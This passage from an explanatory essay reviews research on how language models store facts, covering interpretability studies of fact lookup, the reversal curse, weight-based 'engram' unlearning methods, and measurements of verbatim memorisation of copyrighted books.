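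Experiments by Google DeepMind contradicted three predictions of this hypothesis. First, if every neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers wouldn't depend on one another's output, but cutting the connections between them damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2. Second, the same neurons should have mattered for everything the model knows about one person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time, and found that how much a neuron mattered for one fact was almost unrelated to how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years. Third, the neurons that feed the head in layer 16 should have combined the two names themselves, but they typically did less than a quarter of the combining, and earlier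 neurons did the rest.

The second hypothesis was that early layers give each full name an arbitrary code, nearly at right angles to every other name's code, and later layers look up the sport under that code. This would solve the problem of overlapping keys in the four-weight memory. But arbitrary codes would contain no information about sports, and a simple readout trained on the early layers already did better than chance and improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which purely arbitrary coding wouldn't explain. A looser version may still be right, since the layers do partly destroy the additive structure of the names and the readout improves noticeably between layers 4 and 5. The team found this version very hard to prove or refute.

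One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and disabling it raised the model's error on baseball players by about as much as if the probability of "baseball" had dropped from 85% to 75%. It also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it wasn't purely a baseball neuron. More importantly, it was involved in recalling the sport of baseball players in general and was not an entry for any one player.

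### Why the lookup didn't come apart

The team concluded that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, which in hindsight it found not very surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett played baseball, so there is almost no general rule to learn. A network can fit a long list of unrelated pairs in many ways, most of which probably have no meaningful intermediate steps. The team recommended treating these early layers as one large lookup table and studying how later layers use its output.

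"Lookup table" here describes the model's behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model looks answers up. Anything that gives a fixed answer to each name on a finite list can be written as a table, even if it computes each answer afresh.

The failure doesn't establish reconstruction either. The team studied one kind of fact in one model, and 1,500 athletes are few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers. A better method might find parts that this one missed. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct MLPs that hold chosen pairs of keys and values, so lookup is possible in such layers, though training might not produce the same arrangement. The athletes study does count against the idea that a small set of neurons stands for Michael Jordan and supplies all the facts about him.

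### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the later stages, mainly in the same Pythia model. They estimated how much each component directly raised the score of each possible answer, and found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- *Subject heads* attend to the name and extract facts about the person, whether or not these answer the question.
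- *Relation heads* attend to words like "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the person is.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do some of each.
- *MLP layers* raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The scores below are invented to show how these contributions can add up for Michael Jordan. The last column is the probability that softmax would assign to "basketball" if these were the only three candidates.

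| Contribution | basketball | NBA | tennis | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 24% |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 5 | 94% |

The subject heads support both "basketball" and "NBA", and the relation heads support both "basketball" and "tennis", so neither set can single out the answer alone. The model outputs "basketball" because it is the only candidate that both sets support. This also explains why the runners-up in real models tend to include other facts about the person as well as wrong answers of the right type.

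Some subject heads extracted "basketball" even when the prompt was about which country Jordan was from. If the person and the question together selected one entry, this should not happen. The model seems to retrieve more than the question requires and to use other contributions to outweigh the irrelevant part.

This gives limited support to reconstruction. The relation heads and MLP layers raise the score for tennis as much for Jordan as for a tennis player, so whatever distinguishes the two must come from their names. Additive contributions explain how the model selects from the information it has about Jordan, but not how the early layers produced that information. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of facts, and their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the person in larger models.

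### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar pair of routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the model reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general route in which the word "sport" makes the names of sports more likely outputs.

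Their main example of recall takes two steps. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The team trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, many of them recognisable, approximate what the MLP neurons do. They used a program to calculate which features influenced which others on this prompt, then grouped related features by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also had a direct connection to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas step.

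To check this account, the team changed the activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the team then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

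The swap shows that an intermediate representation of Texas affected the answer, and that the second step could use a representation of another state instead. A memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't have produced "Sacramento". In this case, the model built its answer from parts it also uses for other questions. But each part is itself a recalled fact, and the experiment doesn't determine whether the step from Texas to Austin is a lookup.

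The replacement model also limits what the account can establish, because it reproduces the original imperfectly and uses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The team reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The changes to Claude's actual answers are the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on the replacement being accurate in every detail. They show that the two-step route can control the answer, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes.

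### One fact, several tasks

A database can use the same entry for the capital of France to answer an open question, fill in a blank or check a statement. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether language models work this way.

The first analysis covered 105 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, which its developers published from throughout its training. If each fact had a single entry, a model that could already use a fact in one task should be able to use it in any other task it had learned. In 47.9% of 1,031 fact-task combinations, the model couldn't do so by the expected point. For a larger model the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% under a stricter standard for knowing a fact.

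This is weaker evidence against a single entry than it seems. Recognising the right answer among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single trace that gradually got stronger would also let the model answer multiple-choice questions first. The results partly fit this explanation. Excluding statement checking, which the model learned late, facts that first appeared in recognition tasks carried over to other tasks in only 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% for facts from tasks that required producing the answer. But even facts from those tasks often failed to carry over.

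In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask for each fact and task to select a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. Training favoured sets whose removal disrupted that answer, and whose activations could restore it when placeholders replaced the name in the prompt. It also penalised any effect on the same fact in other tasks or on other facts in the same task. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its target by 29–89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders.

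The masks are so specific partly because the researchers trained them to be, and Wang and Veitch's success with random attention heads is another reason for caution. Still, if the model used the same components to read the same entry in every task, no mask could have disrupted one task without affecting the others. Perhaps the masks blocked the path from a shared entry to one kind of answer. But they also left other facts in the same task intact, so that path would have to be specific to the fact as well.

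Masking a task's own components had less effect when the model reasoned in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, it lowered accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers but by only 12–30% for answers after reasoning. Masking another task's components had more effect on answers after reasoning. Even the most damaging choice lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, compared with 11–31% for answers after reasoning. Writing out intermediate steps apparently lets the model use several routes to the same fact.

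### Facts that work in one direction

A model may be able to recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". For example, after training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", a model may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. In their tests, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

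Chughtai and colleagues think one-way components can partly explain this. Early layers add facts to the name "Tereshkova", and later heads extract "first woman in space" from the result. Training on the sentence strengthens this route, but not one from "first woman in space" to the name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates word order from the meaning of the relation. Its models handled inverse relations about as well as the original ones when the question kept the trained word order, but did much worse when the question reversed it.

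The problem is smaller in recent models but hasn't disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. The training data may well contain these facts in both orders, so this test is easier than the original one, which used newly taught sentences.

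In multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than others. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But a model could also recognise the answer using the forward direction alone. If asked which of four bands played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it could recall the Boardwalk from "Oasis" and match that to the question. Reasoning may help for the same reason, since a model that writes down candidates can check each one in the forward direction.

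Changes to training can also reduce the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports that training models to fill in masked words helps only if it explicitly makes them predict the entity the reversed question asks for. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes a different model design that partly overcomes the curse without such a workaround.

Models could store facts and still recall them in only one direction, though one-way recall is sometimes cited as evidence that they don't store facts. It counts against a single record that can be looked up from either end, but an ordinary index also works in one direction. One-way recall also counts somewhat against the idea that models reconstruct facts, because a system that worked out answers from a general understanding of who did what should answer the reversed question easily.

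### Lookup or reconstruction?

On either reading, the weights must contain some information about individual athletes. If the three sports were equally common and names gave no hint, recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes correctly would require about $1{,}500\times\log_2 3\approx 2{,}400$ bits. Real names give some hints, which lowers the figure, but general knowledge of sport can't supply the rest. The main question is whether this information forms separate entries, perhaps spread over several layers, or whether the model derives the sport from features that many athletes share.

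The evidence so far suggests a mixture of lookup and reconstruction. Turning a name into a list of facts looks more like lookup, because it hardly depends on the question and the link between a name and its facts is mostly arbitrary. Selecting one of those facts, or combining two of them as in the Dallas example, looks more like reconstruction. We don't know how separately the early layers represent each athlete, because nobody has managed to reverse-engineer those layers.

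Invented athletes could help separate the two readings. Suppose researchers trained a model on thousands of them, each with a team and a home town. For half of the athletes, the sport would follow from the team. For the other half, the researchers would assign it at random, so that nothing else about the athlete could reveal it. They would then damage the model's knowledge of an athlete's team and check whether it still gave the right sport. If it did in both groups, and a further change could remove one athlete's sport from its answers to every kind of question without affecting teammates, that would be strong evidence for separate entries. If the model lost the sport along with the team in the first group, it would have been deriving the sport from the team. Real athletes may well fall into both groups, because many related facts support a famous player's sport, while little more than the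 name supports an obscure player's.

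## Brain-science criteria for a memory trace applied to language models

Neuroscientists test for an engram by changing cells and watching what the animal does. Researchers can change any weight in a language model, so the same tests ought to be easier there. In the essay *In Search of the Engram in LLMs*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) argued that two teams had already found engrams in language models without using the word. One team had moved skills from one model to another, and the other had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

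The work on skills comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a task such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Then they looked for a small set of weights that would carry the skill back into the original model. They called this grafting:

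$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}$$

For each weight, $\gamma$ is 1 if the grafted model takes the fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps the original. A training procedure chose which weights to take. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, usually recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 88.0%, while guessing would score about 50%. Equally small sets of random weights did much worse, and so did the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. When the team trained one model on eight tasks at once, the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones.

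Kim and colleagues compare this grafting experiment to the Tokyo experiment, in which light shrank the spines behind one motor skill. But the Tokyo group tested necessity, while Panigrahi and colleagues tested sufficiency by adding weights for a skill to a model that lacked it. The grafted weights also work only in a model that already handles English, so they can't be the whole skill.

Whether a small graft exists depends on how the model was trained. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a very common training algorithm, no small graft worked well unless they also penalised changes to the weights. Two models can perform a task about equally well even if the skill can be localised to a small set of weights in only one of them.

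Kim and colleagues incorrectly describe Meng and colleagues' causal tracing as an experiment with two landmarks. In their version, researchers record the activations for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, give the model a prompt about the Colosseum, and insert the recorded activations at one layer to see whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". Meng and colleagues used only one prompt at a time. They ran it with and without added noise, and restored activations from the clean run in the noisy run.

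The essay's version would be a stronger test than restoring part of a damaged run, which is more like a repair. It would also be closer to the experiments on mice, because the activations for the tower would have to override those for the Colosseum, much as light made mice freeze in a box that had never harmed them. But in both versions, researchers insert activations recorded while the model answers a question. An engram is a lasting change, so its counterpart in a transformer has to be in the weights.

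### From four criteria to one formula

Three of the essay's four authors later helped develop a method that works on the weights. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept by a set of target inputs, which involve the concept, and a set of reference inputs, which don't. For "cat", the targets are photographs of cats and the references are photographs of other things. The method then searches each layer for a matrix $W^+$, the part of the layer's weights responsible for its response to the targets.

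Let $W_0$ be the layer's weights before learning and $W_1$ its weights afterwards. $X^+$ contains the vectors that enter the layer for the target inputs, and $X^-$ those for the reference inputs. Three of the criteria then become conditions on $W^+$:

| Criterion | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | $(W_1-W^+)X^+\approx W_0X^+$ | Without the trace, the layer responds to targets as it did before learning |
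| Sufficiency | $(W_0+W^+)X^+\approx W_1X^+$ | With the trace added, the untrained layer responds as the trained one does |
| Specificity | $W^+X^-\approx 0$ | The trace makes no difference to reference inputs |

The fourth criterion, reactivation, determines what the conditions compare, which is the layer's internal output and not the model's final answer.

The first two conditions are equivalent within a single matrix, where adding and subtracting are exact opposites. Both can be rearranged as $W^+X^+\approx(W_1-W_0)X^+$. In the brain, however, cells can meet one condition and fail the other.

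Kwon and colleagues then make a large simplification. They treat the weights before learning as zero, so that everything in the trained matrix $W$ counts as learned. The $W^+$ that best fits the conditions, in the sense of having the smallest total squared error, is

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+\left(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-\right)^{\dagger}$$

- $\Sigma^+$, which equals $X^+X^{+\top}$, is a table that adds up how strongly the target inputs use each direction in the layer's input. $\Sigma^-$ does the same for the reference inputs.
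- The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which works like division but leaves out directions that no input uses.
- Together, $\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$ is a filter, $P$. It lets each direction through roughly in proportion to the targets' share of its use.
- Multiplying $W$ by the filter gives the part of the weights that acts on those directions.

The researchers remove the concept by subtracting $\alpha W^+$ from every layer's weights, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They only need to run the inputs through the model once, with no further training.

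Kwon and colleagues start their derivation from a stricter requirement, that the trace have exactly no effect on reference inputs. If the reference inputs together span every direction, only a matrix of zeros meets this requirement, and there would be no trace to find. The formula is therefore a compromise, and they describe the filter as soft.

### The formula in two dimensions

The second version of the four-weight memory makes a convenient example. The Eiffel Tower's key is $(1,0)$, the Colosseum's is $(0,1)$, and the columns of the matrix are Paris and Rome. With one input about the tower as the target and one about the Colosseum as the reference,

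$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\2&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^+=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^-=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The two tables add up to the identity matrix, which is its own inverse. The filter is then just $\Sigma^+$, and

$$W^+=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\2&-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

This is exactly the Paris association, which we can subtract without affecting Rome. This time we only had to know which inputs were about the tower, not that the tower's value was Paris.

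Now suppose there are four inputs about the tower, and that one further reference input, perhaps about Paris in general, also produces the key $(1,0)$. The targets then account for four of the five uses of the first direction:

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^+=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0\\1.6&0\end{bmatrix}$$

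Subtracting this trace leaves $(0.2,0.4)$, a fifth of the Paris vector, and removes four fifths of the response to the new reference input. With one input about the tower instead of four, the filter would let through 0.5 instead of 0.8. The size of the trace thus depends on how many examples the researchers collect, even though the weights stay the same.

### Results in image classifiers

Kwon and colleagues removed one class from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the result with a classifier retrained without that class. Their main score is 1 if the two are equally accurate on the removed class, the other classes and the test set. The engram method scored 0.984 at its best strength, and the best competing method scored 0.956. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 0.983 and 0.980.

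CIFAR-100 groups similar classes together, such as kinds of tree. Removing one class lowered accuracy on the others in its group by only 0.80 percentage points on average, and hardly affected classes outside the group.

Accuracy is a weak test here because a classifier has a separate output for each class. Blocking the output for "cat" would also stop it from recognising cats and leave the other classes almost untouched. Kwon and colleagues therefore measured how easily the removed class could still be distinguished from the others inside the network. A classifier retrained without the class scored 0.410. The edited classifier scored 0.611 at the edit strength that gave the best accuracy result, so it still separated the class more clearly than the retrained one did. A stronger edit lowered the score to 0.379 but matched the retrained classifier's accuracy less well.

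### Forgetting invented authors

For language models, Kwon and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on the whole set and then tried to remove a tenth of it, or 400 examples. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides the software and the scores for this test. Among the rival methods, AltPO, which trains the model to prefer alternative answers, did best overall.

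| | Exact memorisation (lower is better) | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Never trained on the target tenth | 0.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| AltPO | 0.095 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Engram, same strength everywhere | 0.007 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.698 |
| Engram, strength adapted to each matrix | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.818 |

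The exact memorisation score measures how many tokens of the original answers the model reproduces, on a scale set by the first two rows. A score of 0.028 means that 2.8% of the gap remains between a model that learned these answers and one that never did, not that the model still produces 2.8% of the text. The engram method did better on this measure than every method it was compared with, and it took about two minutes, while the others took tens of minutes or longer.

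The privacy score measures how well four statistical attacks can distinguish the edited model from one that was never trained on the target answers. The engram method scored 0.483 on the most successful attack, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76 (or 0.24 if the difference is in the opposite direction), where 0.5 is chance. The edited model no longer reproduces the answers, but it still responds to them differently from text it wasn't trained on, so a low memorisation score can't show that the knowledge is gone.

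### A trace for any set of inputs

The formula returns a trace for any division of the inputs, even a meaningless one. In the two-dimensional example, if the target and reference sets both contain the same pair of inputs, one about the tower and one about the Colosseum, then both tables are the identity matrix, the filter is one half, and $W^+$ is exactly half of the memory. The trace for a random tenth of a large collection of text would be roughly a tenth of every weight. The formula would also return traces for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

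So the existence of a trace proves nothing, and researchers need to test how removing it affects the model. One control would be to repeat the procedure with random sets of answers. A better one would use models that never learned the target facts. Dorna and colleagues have already trained 30 of these and 30 that did learn the facts. If the traces in both groups looked alike, the method would be detecting a kind of input rather than a memory. Researchers could also put an author's birthplace in the prompt and ask the edited model to repeat it. The model should still be able to do this if it has lost only the fact, but not if it has lost the ability to process questions about the author.

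Treating all trained weights as learned from zero causes a further problem in language models. Llama had learned English long before it was fine-tuned on the invented authors, and its final weights are the earlier weights plus a change. The trace therefore splits into two parts:

$$W_{\text{final}}P=W_{\text{earlier}}P+\Delta W\,P$$

Only the second part contains anything that fine-tuning added. When Kwon and colleagues removed that part alone, exact memorisation fell only to 0.617, whereas removing the whole trace lowered it to 0.028. Much of the method's success therefore came from subtracting weights that the model had before it encountered these authors. Subtracting those weights can block the answers, but the model can't have stored the answers in them.

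Kwon and colleagues explain the poor result differently. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, and if the target for each layer is its earlier behaviour instead of zero, the errors accumulate. Avoiding this would require solving the layers one after another, which they consider too much computation for a whole language model. Their explanation may be right, and someone could test it on a network of a few layers, where the slower calculation is feasible.

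Kwon and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way in their appendices. They write that the method finds "functionally separable subspaces of the trained manifold" and doesn't reconstruct what each concept contributed during learning. It also mixes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, works only on models that have finished training, and needs someone to supply the target and reference inputs. They regard the first limit as a feature of their approach, and they keep the word "engram" because they think the components pass all four tests. But an engram is by definition something an experience left behind, and they give up that part of the definition in the appendices.

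The formula also depends less on neuroscience than its derivation suggests. Unified Concept Editing, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators, uses almost the same algebra but was developed without any theory of memory. It adds a small constant before the inversion, and this difference matters in practice, since the method scored 0.659 overall on TOFU.

### Query, key and gate weights

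Kwon and colleagues also mapped where the traces were largest relative to the original weights. In Llama, the largest were in three kinds of matrix. The query and key weights determine how much each token attends to the others, and the gate weights control which values pass through the middle of an MLP layer. To test the map, the team edited different sets of weights:

| Weights edited | Exact memorisation | Utility | Overall |
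|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.819 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.928 | 0.819 |
| Query and key | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.968 | 0.238 |

They conclude from this that the target memory resides in the query, key and gate weights. However, the edit in the last row removed about half of the memorisation, slightly more than editing the query and key weights did, although they write that it completely failed to unlearn. Its overall score is low mainly because its privacy score is 0.099. The first row also matches the version of the method that edits most strongly where the traces are largest. If the other weights kept their low edit strengths when edited alone, editing them was bound to have less effect.

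The map may contain little information specific to these authors. In Llama, the query, key and value weights of a layer all receive the same input, so the formula gives them the same filter. Any difference between them on the map must come from the matrices themselves, and query and key weights might stand out for many other kinds of text. Computing the map for a model that never learned the authors would show whether the pattern depends on having learned them.

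Work on fact editing identified different weights. ROME changes the output matrix of an MLP layer, not the query, key or gate weights. The two findings can both be right if the output weights help supply the content and the other three control access to it. Removing access would then produce something like a silent engram. But neither method may show where anything is stored, since Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in many places.

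Agreement between two such methods wouldn't prove much either. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method's location against another's is circular, because it measures only whether the methods agree. They instead train facts into weights chosen in advance. Someone could use the same technique to confine facts to the MLP output weights and then compute the engram map. If the query and key weights still stood out, the map would not show where the facts were.

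A simpler control is to edit the same number of randomly chosen weights with the same strength. Panigrahi and colleagues included random sets in their comparison, but the test of the engram map did not. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, describes controlled experiments in which editing randomly selected regions worked as well as editing regions chosen by a search.

### Several removals in a row

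If each trace were an independent part of the weights, researchers could remove several in any order and get the same model. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues similarly propose that the result of combining two concepts doesn't depend on the order in which a model learns them. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested the idea by using Kwon and colleagues' software on three small models and six facts, including which cities the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the Colosseum are in.

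The order of removal mattered in all three models, and more for the facts about the tower and the Louvre than for two unrelated facts. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the tower and Louvre facts in one order left the Colosseum's answer with a probability of about 43% per token. The other order reduced it to about 0.15%, although neither edit targeted the Colosseum. Calculating all the traces at the start also produced different weights from calculating each one after the previous edit, and the difference was 61–71% of the size of the whole edit.

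The formula suggests that this happens because each trace depends on the inputs to a layer, and subtracting one trace changes the inputs to every later layer. Even within one layer, the order matters when two filters overlap.

Removed facts also partly came back. In Qwen2-0.5B, the probability of the tower's answer fell from about 95% to 0.01% per token after its removal, then rose to 0.8% after Schessl removed the Colosseum fact and an unrelated fact about insulin. That is still so low that a user would probably notice no difference, but the rise shows that a later edit can partly undo an earlier one even when it targets a different fact.

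Schessl doesn't dispute the results for single edits. The models were small, and he calculated the traces from only four sentences per fact and ten neutral ones. The formula uses this reference text to determine what to protect, so having so little of it may have caused some of the damage to other facts. A larger test with thousands of reference sentences would show how much.

### Which kind of memory?

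Memory researchers distinguish memory for events, for general facts and for skills. In the blog post *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, Kwon recalls that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan asked him which kind the AI engram was. Kwon had no immediate answer. He later decided that Dayan had asked about the function of memory, whereas he was interested in its structure. Neurons that release dopamine do a different job from neurons that release noradrenaline, but both are neurons because they share the same basic design. Kwon hopes for a similar definition that would cover every kind of memory, and proposes the change in the weights that learning produces. He argues that if a system stores a memory at all, the memory has to be in that change.

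This is a reasonable definition of retention, but it isn't what the formula in *AI Engram* measures. The formula uses all of the trained weights, and the version based on the change did badly.

Dayan's question also affects which tests are relevant. Recognising cats is something like a skill, and the answers about invented authors are general facts. For a memory of an event or of one particular document, the history of the trace would matter too, as it does in Robins's argument. The formula does not include how or when the model learned anything.

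### Which criteria the traces meet

Necessity has the best support of the four criteria, if we accept the looser standard common in biology. Subtracting the trace nearly always stops the model from giving the original answers. Specificity holds well for image classifiers but less well for Llama, whose accuracy on the remaining authors and on general knowledge, one part of the utility score, fell to 86% of its original level.

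Kwon and colleagues calculate the trace from the model's activity on the target inputs after training, so it is bound to respond to those inputs and automatically meets the reactivation criterion. In mice, the criterion can fail, because the cells that were active during learning might stay inactive at recall.

They haven't tested sufficiency in a language model. Their closest test used networks that compress and redraw pictures of faces. Adding more of a trace exaggerated features such as glasses, but those networks could already draw glasses. A test in a language model would add the trace for the invented authors to a model that has never learned about them, then check whether it can answer the questions. Skill grafting comes closer to meeting this criterion, but for broad skills rather than single facts.

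The evidence therefore supports location only in the sense that Paris had a location in the four-weight memory. Researchers can subtract a pattern that affects the target much more than the rest, but the pattern spans the weights of every layer, and in Llama much of it predates the facts in question. None of these experiments tests whether the model looks up an entry. They also don't show that the trace contains a copy of the answers, because researchers need the target text to calculate the trace and haven't read any text back out of it.

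## Memorised song lyrics and books, in measurements and in court

Verbatim reproduction of a song lyric or a novel is the strongest case for saying that a model contains a copy of something, because anyone can compare the output with the original. Researchers have tested for such reproduction with 200 books, and courts in Munich and London have decided what it means for copyright.

### The probability of an exact continuation

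To test for memorisation, researchers usually take a passage from the training data, give the model the first part, and check whether its likeliest continuation matches the rest exactly. The result is a yes or a no. But chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, according to its probability, so they can continue the same words in many ways. It is more informative to calculate how often a model would produce the exact continuation:

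$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_{100}$ are the tokens of a passage, and the model receives the first 50. Each factor is the probability the model gives to the passage's next token, given all the tokens before it. A single run over the passage yields all 50 factors, so researchers don't need to generate thousands of continuations and count the matches.

The product shrinks quickly unless the model is almost certain of every token:

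| Average probability per token (geometric mean) | Probability of all 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 1 in $10^{15}$ |
| 0.871 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.986 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Fluency in English isn't enough to reach the lower rows. After "She opened the", a fluent model might predict "door", "window" or "letter", and a page of a novel contains many such choices. A model that gets fifty tokens right about half the time has almost certainly learned that passage.

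### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated this probability for 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model would produce its second half at least once in 1,000 attempts.

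That threshold sounds low, so the team checked whether models reach it by chance. Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, can't have memorised books published in 2025, because its training data ended in July 2024. In one such novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even one in $10^{15}$, which is a trillionth of the threshold.

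A second control used Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only a few famous quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned from other sources. Extraction can therefore show that a model has retained a text, but not which document the text came from. This is the problem of history that Robins raised about distributed traces, and it matters little if the question is only whether the model has retained the text.

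Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but some of the exceptions were dramatic. The table gives the percentage of a book's text that a model would reproduce at least as often as the column heading indicates, when given the preceding 50 tokens:

| Book and model | 1% of attempts | 10% of attempts | 50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
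| First *Harry Potter* book, Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| First *Harry Potter* book, Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books, so being in the training data isn't enough for a book to be memorised. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised 4% and 6%, so size doesn't fully explain memorisation either. Averages hide differences between books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 passed the test in Llama 3.1 70B, although it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

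How much a model can recite also depends on how much of the text it is given as a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800. Failure to reproduce a text from a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised it.

Reproducing short passages doesn't prove that a model can produce a whole book, because the test supplies real text before each passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore started Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it write the first *Harry Potter* book, 50 tokens at a time. Their search method kept the eight most likely versions of the text at each step. The model received at most the latest 3,000 tokens, so it was soon working entirely from its own output. When it produced an end-of-text token, the program inserted the next chapter heading.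 The final text was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics.

### "There is nowhere else it could be"

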